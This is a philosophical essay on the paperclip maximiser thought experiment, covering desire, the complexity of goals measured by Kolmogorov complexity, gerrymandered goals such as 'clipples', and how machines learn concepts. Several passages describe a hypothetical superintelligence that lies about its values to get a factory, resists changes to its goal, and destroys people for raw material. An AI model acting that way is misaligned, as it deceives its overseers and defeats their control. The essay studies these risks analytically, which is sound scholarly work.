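Street's critics raise the opposite worry about an ideally coherent Caligula, whose desire for other people to suffer is all too easy to understand. According to a reader's comment on exapologist (2013), in *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, Street answers that Caligula may have reason to do what he does even though it is morally wrong. Her method is supposed to show that a concern makes sense for the person who has it, not that anybody should approve of it.

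Something like Street's method works well on a person who loves paperclips. A retired toolmaker might think the paperclip is the best thing anybody ever made out of wire. It has no moving parts, and it holds paper together by its own springiness without making a hole. He might straighten bent ones and hate to see people throw them away. We can all see what he likes about paperclips, even if few of us share his enthusiasm.

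People can have good reasons to want millions of paperclips. In 1998, a school in Whitwell, Tennessee, began to collect six million of them, one for each Jew murdered in the Holocaust. The pupils chose paperclips because Norwegians had worn them as a sign of solidarity during the German occupation. But the pupils wanted the paperclips for a memorial, and six million of them in a sealed vault that nobody knew about would not have been one.

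We can test the toolmaker much as Chappell tested Indy, by offering him a choice between a happy afternoon looking at a million beautiful but illusory paperclips and the creation of a million real ones on a planet that nobody will ever visit. If he chooses the illusion, he wanted the enjoyment and not the paperclips. If he chooses the real ones, we may still be able to understand him, since plenty of people want rare birds to survive on islands they will never see.

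He still wouldn't want exactly what the maximiser wants. He admires a good design, and a millionth copy doesn't make the design any better. He would rather have one well-made paperclip than two that barely hold a page, whereas the machine would take the two if they passed its test for paperclips and lasted as long. The details that make his interest intelligible also give him preferences the maximiser doesn't have.

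A creature that isn't human could be more like the maximiser. Newly hatched goslings become attached to the first moving thing they see, which is why they followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz around. We can imagine intelligent creatures becoming attached to paperclips in the same way. They would be anxious when there were only a few paperclips, happier with every new one, and miserable when one rusted through.

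These creatures want more than to avoid misery. Parents are miserable when their children come to harm because they care about the children. Most would refuse a pill that stopped them from minding, since it would do nothing for the children. If the wire-loving creatures would also refuse the pill, and would give up their own happiness for paperclips they would never see, then they want the paperclips themselves.

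We could see that paperclips mattered to these creatures, and we might pity one whose paperclips had all rusted, but we still couldn't say what was good about paperclips. Street could accept this, since she thinks things are valuable only because someone values them. Anscombe would ask whether being precious to somebody is one of the many forms of good.

If the right history is enough to make a creature want something for its own sake, then a creature could want almost anything in this way, and the premise that no one could want paperclips for their own sake fails. If history isn't enough, the premise depends on a list of goods that humans recognise. We would find it very hard to sympathise with a creature that wanted something not on the list, but it is hard to believe that such a creature would want nothing.

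### A target without a desire

The usual paperclip maximiser is unlike these creatures, because it need not feel anything about paperclips. On LessWrong, the philosopher David Pearce suggested that imprinting, electrodes in the brain's reward centres, conditioning and indoctrination could make paperclips seem supremely valuable to a biological mind, producing a fanatical paperclip fetishist. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something different, a machine that considers only questions of fact. It has no pleasure or pain, and it does not think that paperclips have some further quality that makes them worth having.

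Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if a machine can answer the factual question of how many paperclips each action would produce, then "a paperclip-seeking agent is constructed by hooking up that answer to motor output" (quoted in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, 2024). Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to explain what would stop someone from making that connection.

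Pearce could not see how a superintelligence would keep the goal of maximising paperclips once it understood suffering. He argued that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by agony has not understood it, and that a machine that did understand it would have made a momentous discovery about the world. Another contributor parodied the argument by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips simply hasn't understood their ineffable appeal.

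Yudkowsky replied that understanding a feeling can mean two things. In the sense that matters for getting things done, a machine understands happiness if it can predict what happy and unhappy people will do, including what they will write about how indescribable happiness is. It could do that without being happy. In the other sense, nobody truly knows a feeling unless it moves them. But then, he pointed out, no human could know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, since anyone who did would start making paperclips. A critic in the discussion insisted that the machine might predict every response to pain and still not know that pain hurts. That may be true, but it would not help Pearce's argument unless the machine also had some reason to find out and to care.

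The exchange makes Anscombe's experiment look much less useful for machines. Another contributor said that people are wrong to imagine that the maximiser, if asked about the beauty of joy, would reply by describing the beauty of paperclips. Anscombe's man with the saucer of mud could give an honest answer, but the maximiser would say whatever led to the most paperclips. If we asked it what was good about them, it would give a moving speech on the elegance of bent wire if that would persuade us to build it a factory, and it would say nothing if silence worked better.

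The machine also wouldn't defend paperclips in an argument about values. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) imagines asking it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It would normally refuse, but only because, as Bostrom explained, the change would lead to fewer paperclips. If an even more powerful AI kidnapped it and ensured that giving up its goal would produce the most paperclips, it would promptly rewrite itself to care about ecosystems.

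That need not mean the machine is indifferent to paperclips. A mother might agree to forget her child for ever if that were the only way to save its life, and nobody would conclude that she didn't love the child. But her choice would be painful, and nothing in Yudkowsky's recipe makes the machine's choice painful.

This suggests a reply on Anscombe's behalf. A system has a target if it selects its actions by whether they bring about a certain result, as a thermostat or a chess program does. It has a desire only if it also matters to the system whether it gets the result. On this view, the maximiser, like a thermostat, has a target but no desires, so it is not a counterexample to any claim about wanting.

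A being could also have desires without targets. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", intelligent beings rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. If such beings are possible, wanting something cannot just be a tendency to bring it about, and the maximiser's efforts are not enough to show that it wants paperclips.

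*Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, a LessWrong post, criticises this kind of argument. According to the post, people at the Singularity Institute would have banned the word "desire" so as to argue about facts instead of definitions. This settles some of the dispute, since both sides can agree that the machine would make paperclips and resist anyone who tried to stop it. They may still disagree about whether anything matters to it. That disagreement is about more than a word, because if the machine could suffer when its paperclips rusted, most people would think we had some reason to keep them dry.

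For the machine itself to want paperclips, it would need feelings that were about paperclips and that helped decide what it did. Having feelings somewhere inside it would not be enough. One LessWrong contributor suggested that if the maximiser modelled human beings in enough detail, the models might feel pleasure and pain, and then part of the machine would feel them too. Another replied that the machine would go on as before unless those parts had some control over its plans or its motors. A suffering model might want its suffering to end, but that would not be a desire for paperclips.

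Suppose first that having a target is enough to have a final goal. The machine then pursues paperclips for their own sake only in the sense that it does not pursue them as a means to anything else. The guise of the good, the thesis that agents want only what they see as good, is false of such a machine, so asking what it finds wonderful about paperclips is as misplaced as asking what a chess program likes about checkmate.

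If a final goal instead requires a desire, then a maximiser without feelings has no final goals, and "it wants paperclips" is only a figure of speech. The conclusion of the philosophical argument would be true of this machine, but the machine would be just as dangerous, since it would still take people apart for their atoms. A machine without feelings would also lack desires whatever its target was. If it ranked its actions by how many people they cured of cancer, it would not want to cure anybody, even though almost everybody shares that target.

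## Whether the paperclip goal is simple

Making paperclips might be an easier goal to give a machine than curing cancer. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says an AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate decimal places of pi forever, or maximise the number of paperclips. He says it "would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values. He later calls counting sand and maximising paperclips "bizarre by our lights", so he thinks a goal can be both simple and bizarre.

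He repeated the claim in a book two years later and added a reason. In an extract from the book, Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), he writes that it is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored in memory, but that it would be very hard to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice.

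This is a good argument about pi but a weak one about paperclips. A program can count the digits in its own memory without knowing anything about the rest of the world. To count paperclips, it would have to find them and tell them apart from hairpins. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that computer languages have no basic term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately using things like mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. They have no basic term for paperclips either. A programmer who defined a paperclip as a bent wire that holds paper together would still have to define wire, paper and holding.

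### Measuring simplicity

The description length of something is the length of its shortest complete specification in a given language. If the language is a programming language, computer scientists call this length Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a very short program can produce a million-digit string that repeats 01 from start to end, by printing "01" 500,000 times. If the digits instead record a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program that produces them is much shorter than the record itself.

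Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. A goal chosen by tossing coins to fill in a huge table of outcomes and scores would almost certainly be impossible to summarise.

A goal's complexity is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of any outcome and returns the right score. Nobody has a general method for finding that program, and mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. A working program for counting paperclips would put an upper limit on the complexity of the paperclip goal, but it would be much harder to show that no shorter program exists. People who argue about whether paperclips or human values are more complex are therefore comparing guesses about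 these lengths.

The answer also depends on the language. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit to how much it can depend on it, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Their result is the invariance theorem. If *K*₁(*x*) is the description length of *x* in one general-purpose programming language, and *K*₂(*x*) is its description length in another, then

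|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. To see why, imagine writing an interpreter, which is a program in the first language that can run any program in the second. Anything with a short description in the second language now has a fairly short one in the first, namely the interpreter followed by the original description. The interpreter adds the same length every time. One can do the same in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

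*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages Lisp and Python. The constant may be large, but it stops mattering once the strings are long enough. Kolmogorov thought that even the complexity of *War and Peace* was more or less independent of the choice of language.

However, the constant *c* can still matter when comparing two particular goals, because their lengths are fixed. If *c* is bigger than the difference in complexity between the goals, the theorem doesn't settle which is simpler. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper about measuring the complexity of short sequences, calls the choice of language a "fundamental problem" for such cases.

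### The same goals in two languages

This example uses invented figures. Suppose one language describes everything by the positions of atoms, and in it a standard paperclip shape takes 400 bits to describe and human flourishing takes a billion. A second language, drawn from a large collection of human writing, has 32,768 words of 15 bits each, so "paperclips" takes 15 bits and "human flourishing" takes 30.

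The gap between the two goals is almost a billion bits in the first language and 15 bits in the second. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for the second language, written in terms of atoms, would have to contain everything the language had taken from human writing. If that took ten billion bits, the theorem would allow the two languages to differ by much more than they do here.

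The two languages could even rank the goals in opposite orders. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a trick for doing this. Suppose we add a rule to the language of atoms that the program "0" runs the whole billion-bit program for human flourishing, and we put a 1 in front of every other program to distinguish it from "0". Human flourishing then has a one-bit description, while the paperclip shape needs 401 bits.

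This looks like cheating, because it only moves the billion bits from the program into the language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that any string, however complex, can be given an arbitrarily short description in a language made for the purpose. But no language can do this for every string at once, so somebody has to choose which things get short names. English has a short name for paperclips because English speakers often need to ask for them.

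The right language depends on what the builders already have. The first language roughly fits programmers who start with only arithmetic and memory addresses, and Bostrom's claim looks plausible for them, at least for a bare shape. If the machine had already learned human concepts, the second language would be a closer fit, and its builders would save very few bits by choosing paperclips over flourishing.

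### An argument about bent wire

Will Newsome, who had been working at the Singularity Institute for a year, took the opposite view in a LessWrong discussion about possible minds. He tentatively thought paperclip maximisers would be harder to build than Friendly AI, the institute's term for a superintelligence with goals that are good for humanity. Someone replied that the only hard part of building a superintelligent paperclip maximiser was the superintelligence, and that friendliness was harder to specify because there were so many ways to get it wrong.

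Newsome answered that paperclips take a lot of work to specify. The machine would need a stable idea of what a paperclip is, and it would have to keep the same goal while it rewrote its own code. He also claimed that paperclips have a much higher Kolmogorov complexity than human values if the description language starts with the sort of thing one could learn from the laws of physics.

His reason was that there might be a short way to point to human values. A machine could look back at the process that created it, or search the universe for things that steer events towards goals, and either way it would find human beings, though he added that it might mostly find memes, the ideas that spread from person to person. Paperclips would come later in the search because, he said, they depend on human evolution as much as human values do, and also on "a whole bunch of random cultural stuff".

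Newsome is right that a pointer can be much shorter than the thing it points to, as a shelf number is shorter than a book. But a machine that had found human beings would still need a rule for working out what they value from what they do and say, and people's behaviour usually fits more than one answer. Learning which objects people call paperclips might be easier for the machine than learning what would be good for them.

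Another contributor thought Newsome had misunderstood the word "paperclipper", which people used for any machine that fills the universe with copies of something. The contributor argued that it would be hard to specify paperclips, but much easier to build such a machine if the builders didn't care what it copied. Newsome agreed that a machine that made arbitrary things would be easier to build than Friendly AI, and said he had meant only things as peculiar as paperclips.

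The next suggestion was to give the machine a shape to copy. It would not have to decide whether every odd object was a paperclip, so the description should take no more than about a hundred bytes. Someone replied, "A hundred bytes in what language?" An AI would not start out with human concepts of shape and material. And if it understood human concepts well enough to know what a paperclip is, its builders could just as well type in a description of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The person who made this argument then corrected themselves, since people had described the proposal but had not worked out how to carry it out.

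Someone then offered a recipe for a paperclip. It starts with an iron wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, with 0.2% carbon. Three stretches of the wire, at 2 to 2.5 cm, 2.75 to 3.25 cm and 5.25 to 5.75 cm from one end, are bent into half-circles. All the bends go the same way, so the wire forms an inward spiral.

The recipe doesn't work. Each curved stretch is 5 mm long, which makes each half-circle about 3.2 mm across. After two equal bends in the same direction, the wire is back in line with its first straight section and runs into it. In a real paperclip, the bends have different widths. A human reader hardly notices the mistake, because anyone who has used a paperclip knows what shape the recipe is meant to describe.

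Still, the mistake is easy to correct. A standard paperclip has four straight sections and three bends, so seven lengths and a thickness describe its shape well enough. At ten bits each, these eight numbers take 80 of the 800 bits in a hundred bytes, which leaves a fair amount of room to specify the metal and how much the shape may vary. In a language that already has lengths and chemical elements, the estimate of a hundred bytes seems about right for a bare shape.

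### Staples and figurines

One contributor tried to define paperclips without relying on anyone's description of them. A computer would examine a million paperclips from different manufacturers and find the 10,000 most alike. Any other object would count as a paperclip if, on every feature the computer measured, it was at least as close to one of those 10,000 as another of them was. The computer might choose strange features to compare, but the contributor thought the method would need no human values.

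Whether an object counts as a paperclip depends on which properties the computer compares. If it compared distance from the Earth, a perfect paperclip in another galaxy would not count, and if it compared scratches and dust, hardly any new paperclip would. Someone has to tell the computer to ignore these properties, or it has to learn that people ignore them.

A critic applied the same procedure to people. It would take a million people from different continents, find the 10,000 who are most alike, and count anyone similar enough to them as a person. The contributor did not object, as long as nobody used the test to show that somebody was not a person. The test was meant to identify some clear cases, even if it missed others.

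That answer would not work for a maximiser. If its utility function scores only objects that pass a test, everything else is worth nothing to it. Few people would object if a machine failed to count an unusual paperclip and melted it down to make a standard one, but doing the same to an unusual person would be murder.

Another commenter in the discussion raised borderline cases. They asked whether a staple is a paperclip, since it is a thin piece of shaped metal that holds sheets of paper together. They also asked whether a one-pound figurine of a paperclip counts, and whether using it as a paperweight makes a difference. They suggested that a folder on a computer might be a virtual paperclip, since it keeps documents together.

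According to the comment, such questions don't worry most people because paperclips seem easy to define. They seem easy to define because we assume that only a few differences between objects matter, and that it is obvious which ones. Both assumptions depend on human values. We don't care if a rough definition of a paperclip leaves out some things that we would call paperclips, but we care a great deal if a rough definition of a human being leaves out some humans.

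Human values may seem more complex than paperclips partly because we demand a more accurate description of them. To compare the two at the same level of accuracy, we would need a complete theory of paperclips, which would have to correctly classify staples, figurines and every other object that people might argue about. Nobody has tried to write one, because nobody needs it. A paperclip maximiser would care a great deal about which objects count as paperclips, but it would follow whatever definition it had.

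### Made for paper

A paperclip is an artefact, and we usually classify artefacts partly by what they are for. Plastic triangles and coloured spirals can be paperclips if they hold paper. A perfect copy of the standard paperclip shape in soft lead might not count, because it would bend open as soon as anyone used it. To explain what makes something a paperclip, we have to mention paper, and it is hard to explain what paper is for without mentioning people who write on it and want to keep their pages in order.

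A machine could apply at least three different definitions:

- An object is a paperclip if it has a certain shape and is made of a suitable metal.
- An object is a paperclip if it could hold a few sheets of paper together.
- An object is a paperclip if somebody made it to hold paper together.

The first definition doesn't refer to human life. A machine could apply it in a universe that had never contained paper or people. The second needs a description of paper but no actual paper, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

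If an object counts as a paperclip only when it was made to hold paper together, the usual story has a problem. The maximiser makes paperclips for their own sake, so the ones it made would not count. It would have to find or create a manufacturer with the right purpose, and some paper might have to remain for that purpose to make sense. If an object also needed a reasonable chance of being used, the machine would have a reason to keep offices running. It might treat office workers tyrannically, but it would not turn them all into raw material.

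The storytellers evidently mean something closer to the first or second definition. They usually say "paperclips" and let the reader supply the rest, so the goal seems to have both the familiarity of the everyday word and the simplicity of the bare shape. The invented figures for the two languages also combined the everyday concept with the bare shape, since "paperclips" in the language of human writing does not mean only the standard shape. Specifying exactly that shape would take something like the wire recipe, which would be about 900 bits if it used 60 words. In the language of atoms, the shape would be far simpler than the ordinary concept, at 400 bits compared with perhaps hundreds of millions, but in the language of human writing the ordinary concept would be far simpler.

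If a machine has the ordinary concept of a paperclip, the definition of its goal refers to human beings, although the machine places no value on them. If its concept covers only the shape, its goal is foreign to people in the sense that nothing in it refers to them. The same is true of a goal about perfect spheres or the digits of pi, and those are easy to understand.

### Easy to say, easy to install, easy to satisfy

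People also call a goal simple when it would be easy to give to a machine or easy for an agent to achieve, but a goal can have a short description without being either.

Bostrom's point about happiness explains why an instruction as short as "make everyone happy" would be little use to a programmer. Paperclips may be easier to define, but the programmer would still have to connect the definition to what the machine does. Bostrom says in a footnote to his 2012 paper that the orthogonality thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". He remarks that simple goals would be easier to install, but installing one may still be very hard.

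A contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed a goal that seemed perfectly clear, finding a valid proof of a given theorem from the standard axioms of set theory. A computer can check a finished proof mechanically. A critic replied that the goal was clear only if the machine had enough time. If it ran out, somebody would have to say what counted as its best answer so far. The machine would also have to look after its own hardware and make other decisions under uncertainty, and a definition of a valid proof would not help it with those.

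A goal with a short description has one practical advantage, because an agent needs memory to store its goal and use it when making decisions. Bostrom suggests that a very unintelligent system might therefore be unable to have very complex motivations. A small computer could have a goal about the shape of a wire, even if it could not store a full account of human welfare. But this would limit only small computers, and the machine in the thought experiment is a superintelligence.

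No number of paperclips is enough to satisfy the goal of maximising them, and asking for a fixed number doesn't help much. Bostrom's book describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it has no reason to make more, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. It could recount them, inspect each one for defects, and then build more and more computers to check whether it had overlooked something. Although the instruction is short, the AI might use up a galaxy trying to confirm that it had made a million paperclips.

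A goal that needs a long description can be much easier to satisfy than one with a short description. Suppose an agent wants to print one copy of a particular list of a million random digits. There is no short way to specify the list, but any office printer could print it in an afternoon. If the agent is content with one copy and a quick check, it can then stop.

### Simplicity and having a point

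A goal can be simple or complex whether or not it has an obvious point. The table gives an example of each combination, counting a goal as simple if it is simple to describe in terms of atoms.

| | Point easy to see | Point hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Keeping one's own body warm | Making as many wires as possible in the standard paperclip shape |
| **Complex** | Human flourishing | Laying out black and white pebbles to match a record of a billion coin tosses |

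An agent could pursue warmth by keeping one temperature within a certain range, which takes few bits to specify, and anybody who has been cold can see what is good about it. The goal of maximising paperclips is about as simple, but it is hard to say what would be good about having more of them. If the paperclip goal is alien, then, its simplicity is not the reason.

Complexity doesn't give a goal a point either. The pebble-layer wants a particular sequence of black and white pebbles that would take a billion bits to specify in almost any language, so its goal is far more complex than the maximiser's. People would find that goal harder to state, because nobody could memorise the sequence, and its point at least as hard to see.

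A goal's row in the table also depends on the language used to describe it, but its column does not. In the language of human writing, "human flourishing" is only two words long, so it would move up to the first row, and its point would be just as easy to see. The paperclip goal can move too. If the machine had the ordinary concept of a paperclip, with all its connections to paper and offices, its goal would be complex in the language of atoms and belong in the second row, but it would still be hard to see what was good about a galaxy full of paperclips.

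## Natural and gerrymandered goals

Changing the language used to describe a goal can lengthen or shorten the description, and can make a simple goal look like a patchwork of unrelated things. But some goals may be patchworks in any language, because the things they aim at have no real similarity to one another. Philosophers call such a collection gerrymandered, after the contorted electoral districts politicians draw to win seats. A goal is unnatural in this sense if its target is gerrymandered.

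Paperclips are not an unnatural target merely because people invented them, since "natural" here is not the opposite of "man-made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, one property can be more natural than another even if humans had just as much to do with both. People who use the word this way think the first would still have been more natural if intelligent life had never existed.

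A goal could target any of many unnatural properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, the philosopher David Lewis held that for any set of things, actual or possible, there is a property of belonging to that set. Napoleon's left boot, the planet Neptune and every third paperclip ever made share such a property, and a utility function could count the things that have it.

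### Paperclips until 2100, staples after

Nelson Goodman invented grue, the best-known gerrymandered property, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a chosen date, such as the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is green, and therefore also grue. If this is evidence that all emeralds are green, it seems to be equally good evidence that they are all grue. In that case, the ones that stay in the ground until 2100 are blue. Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the reasoning.

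We can build a goal in the same way by defining a clipple as a paperclip made before 2100 or a staple made later. A clipple maximiser would have the same instrumental goals as a paperclip maximiser, but it might save most of its wire until 2100, because a staple takes less wire than a paperclip and counts for just as much. A slightly different machine, which maximised the number of paperclips in existence at any time before 2100 and the number of staples in existence at any time after, would start melting down its paperclips to make staples at the start of 2100.

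An obvious complaint about "clipple" is that its definition mentions a date. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes Goodman's answer to the same complaint about "grue". He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are observed before the date and blue, or not observed before it and green. Anyone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can then define our colours. According to *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, something is green if it is grue and people have examined it, or bleen and they haven't. In that language, the definition of "green" mentions time, while "grue" needs no definition.

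Suppose a "clipple" is a paperclip made before 2100 or a staple made later, and a "staplip" is a staple made before 2100 or a paperclip made later. People who grew up with these words and had no word for paperclips would have to describe a paperclip maximiser as a machine that aims to make clipples before 2100 and staplips afterwards. They would wonder why it switched targets on an arbitrary date, and would think it more sensible to make clipples throughout.

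We can see that a bent wire is a paperclip without knowing how old it is, but nobody could tell whether it was a clipple without finding out when it was made. This difference breaks the tie in favour of "paperclip" only if looking alike is a real way of being alike. People who use "clipple" could insist that a paperclip of 2099 and a staple of 2101 are alike in the way that matters, since both are clipples. To answer them, we have to say that some similarities hold between the things themselves, whatever words people use.

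### What an interpreter should presume

Lewis defends this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He thinks that properties can be more or less natural, and that physics discovers the most natural ones, such as electric charge. Adding is less natural than charge but more natural than "quadding", an operation the philosopher Saul Kripke invented. Quadding gives the same answer as adding when all the numbers are below a certain limit, and 5 otherwise. Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction", meaning that its description needs an extra "or". A clipple is worse than a paperclip for the same reason.

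Lewis needs natural properties to explain how anyone can want one thing and not another, since conduct alone always fits more than one interpretation. Suppose a worker feeds wire into a machine that drops its products into a sealed crate, which nobody will ever open. On one interpretation, he is 90% sure that the machine makes paperclips and 10% sure that it makes staples. He values a crate of paperclips at 10 and a crate of staples at nothing, so running the machine is worth

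0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

On another interpretation, he is 90% sure that it makes staples, and he values staples at 10. The expected value is again 9, so both interpretations predict that he will go on feeding in wire. Asking him helps less than one would hope, because his answers are more conduct, which a sufficiently perverse interpretation can also accommodate. Lewis argues that one can always construct such an interpretation. If two possible worlds are alike in everything a person sees and does, one can swap the probabilities and values assigned to them without changing any prediction about that person.

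Lewis therefore adds a presumption in favour of natural content. His example is the desire for a long life. We could instead say that a woman wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case wants to live for an even number of weeks. If she knows she was born on a Tuesday, she will make the same choices whichever desire she has. Lewis says we should credit her with the plain desire.

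In his view, to want something just is to be best interpreted as wanting it, and an interpretation is good partly because it uses natural properties. He does not offer this as a discovery about human psychology. Evidence can still override the presumption. Someone might decide to start quadding to tease philosophers, and would then really intend to quadd. But they would have to go out of their way to do so, whereas a person intends addition as long as nothing points towards quaddition.

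The same should hold for machines. If a programmer had programmed a machine to switch to staples in 2100, the code would be good evidence that its goal was clipples. If nothing about the machine pointed to a switch, we should say that its goal was paperclips. But some unnoticed feature of its circuits might still make it switch in 2100, and then everyone who had called it a paperclip maximiser would have been wrong.

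Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that naturalness plays much of a role in ruling out strange explanations of what people do. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup, and someone explains this by saying that she wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering the soup is the way to get one. We rightly reject this explanation because we know that people don't have a basic desire for mud. Naturalness doesn't account for the rejection, since a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a bowl of soup. Schwarz thinks the same sort of knowledge might rule out stranger explanations, such as that Mary wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, since that desire would be even more unusual.

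This is a good account of how we understand Mary, but it doesn't help much with machines. If we assumed that a machine had roughly human tastes, we could never conclude that it wanted paperclips for their own sake, however many it made. If we drop that assumption, we need another reason to say that it wants paperclips and not clipples, and the naturalness of paperclips gives us one. Lewis can agree with Schwarz about mud, because he says a charitable interpreter presumes more about people than that their desires are natural.

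The mud example comes from Anscombe, who objected that the man who wanted it couldn't say what was good about it. Mud isn't a patchwork, and she didn't object to it as one. Someone who wanted an elaborate patchwork might well be able to say what was good about it. For instance, we would understand why someone wanted to own every object that appears in a favourite novel, even if the collection ranged from a teapot to a harpoon.

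### How paperclips score

Paperclips form a fairly natural category, though far from the most natural. Electrons are exactly alike in mass and charge, and perfect spheres are exactly alike in shape. Standard wire paperclips are only roughly alike, but they resemble one another in size, shape, material and stiffness more than the members of most collections do.

If "paperclip" means anything that could hold a few sheets of paper together, maximising paperclips becomes a less natural goal, because plastic triangles and steel spirals share that ability but get it from different structures. Lewis similarly suggests that fragility is too unnatural a property to cause anything, and that a struck glass breaks because of the stresses frozen into it. On this view, a machine that maximised wire of a certain shape would have a more natural goal than one that maximised things that can hold paper.

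Paperclips also have clear edges. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemical composition of the matter change abruptly where Bruce ends but not where the chunk ends, so it is hard even to say which chunk one means. A paperclip is like Bruce, because the steel stops at its surface. But a solid steel girder contains countless overlapping portions of steel with exactly the shape of a paperclip. A machine that counted those portions as paperclips would have no reason to bend wire, and might melt down ordinary paperclips to make a bigger girder. People who hear about the paperclip maximiser assume, without noticing, that it does not count this way.

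Maximising paperclips is not a gerrymandered goal compared with maximising clipples or portions of girder, and it might even be less gerrymandered than the goals of the people who find it strange.

### Human values as the patchwork

Yudkowsky made the case for this in two essays of 24 August 2008. In *Unnatural Categories*, he calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. A summary reprinted by MinibearRex in *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories* gives the example of deciding whether somebody is alive. This sense of "unnatural" is connected to Lewis's, though not quite the same. If people draw a boundary to suit many different concerns, the things inside it may have little else in common.

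Yudkowsky's clearest example is poison. One poison destroys a kidney, and we call it dangerous but not fatal, because people can live with the other kidney. Another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital bed, and we call it fatal. Both poisons destroy an organ and leave a breathing body, so someone who looked only at the physical effects might well put them in the same category. We put them in different categories because we care so much more about brains than kidneys.

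The other essay, *Magical Categories*, is about a machine learning such a category from examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed first teaching machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then basing a more intelligent machine's emotions on this recognition. Yudkowsky imagines training such a machine on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars. Later it becomes superintelligent and considers a molecule shaped like a smiley face, which was in none of the pictures. Counting the molecule as a smile would fit all the training examples, and so would not counting it.

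A machine can learn the wrong concept in an enormous number of ways. A black-and-white picture with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures. A concept of a smile may include or exclude each one, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Examples can eliminate only some of these, and which of the rest the machine learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he thinks may not be true, about a network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 100 photographs, and it then correctly classified another 100. But all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

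Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would never mistake a molecule for a smile. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than about truth. The two men were partly arguing about different things. We can easily tell the *Mona Lisa* from a living woman, but we still say the *Mona Lisa* is smiling. A machine could likewise know exactly how a molecular smiley face differs from a human smile and still count both as smiles, because nobody had told it which differences mattered.

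Hibbard's confidence looks better now than it did then. A current language model will say no if asked whether tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would be a good way to make people happy. It was trained on a vast amount of human writing, which contains far more about what people care about than a few photographs of faces do. Yudkowsky's argument is still serious for cases that nobody has thought of. He says that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether it was murder to switch off life support for a woman whose brain had largely turned to fluid, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide. Today's writing covers that case, but it doesn't cover questions that will first come up in 2200. And a correct answer about smiley faces shows what the model knows, which may differ from what it would pursue if it had the power.

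Yudkowsky says somebody who wanted a universe full of paperclips would have the same trouble. A person who loved paperclips for their own sake might agonise over whether tiny molecular ones were real paperclips, and decide that they weren't. If the question had never occurred to him while he was training his machine, the machine might fill the universe with things he regarded as rubbish.

Human values include friendship, music, fair trials, privacy and not being in pain. A machine that grouped things by their physical or statistical similarities might find no better way to summarise this list than "whatever humans care about". The list would seem as odd to it as "clipple" does to someone who has just heard the definition. People don't notice the oddness because they grew up with the words, just as the people who grew up with "clipple" saw nothing odd in it.

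A defender of human values could reply that the switch in 2100 is arbitrary, while people can give reasons for the boundaries they draw. We distinguish brains from kidneys because a person's memories and personality depend on the brain. That is a good reason to draw the boundary, but it doesn't show that the things on one side of it are physically alike. Human values are also less of a patchwork than they can be made to sound. Pain and injury matter so much in the lives of so many animals that anyone who studied biology carefully would probably need concepts for them. A machine that learned only natural categories might therefore understand injury very well but miss most of what is wrong with an unfair trial.

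### Whether different minds would learn the same concepts

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, is more optimistic about shared concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners studying the same world will form largely the same concepts. Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* quotes a version that covers "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", including human minds and the AIs we are likely to build.

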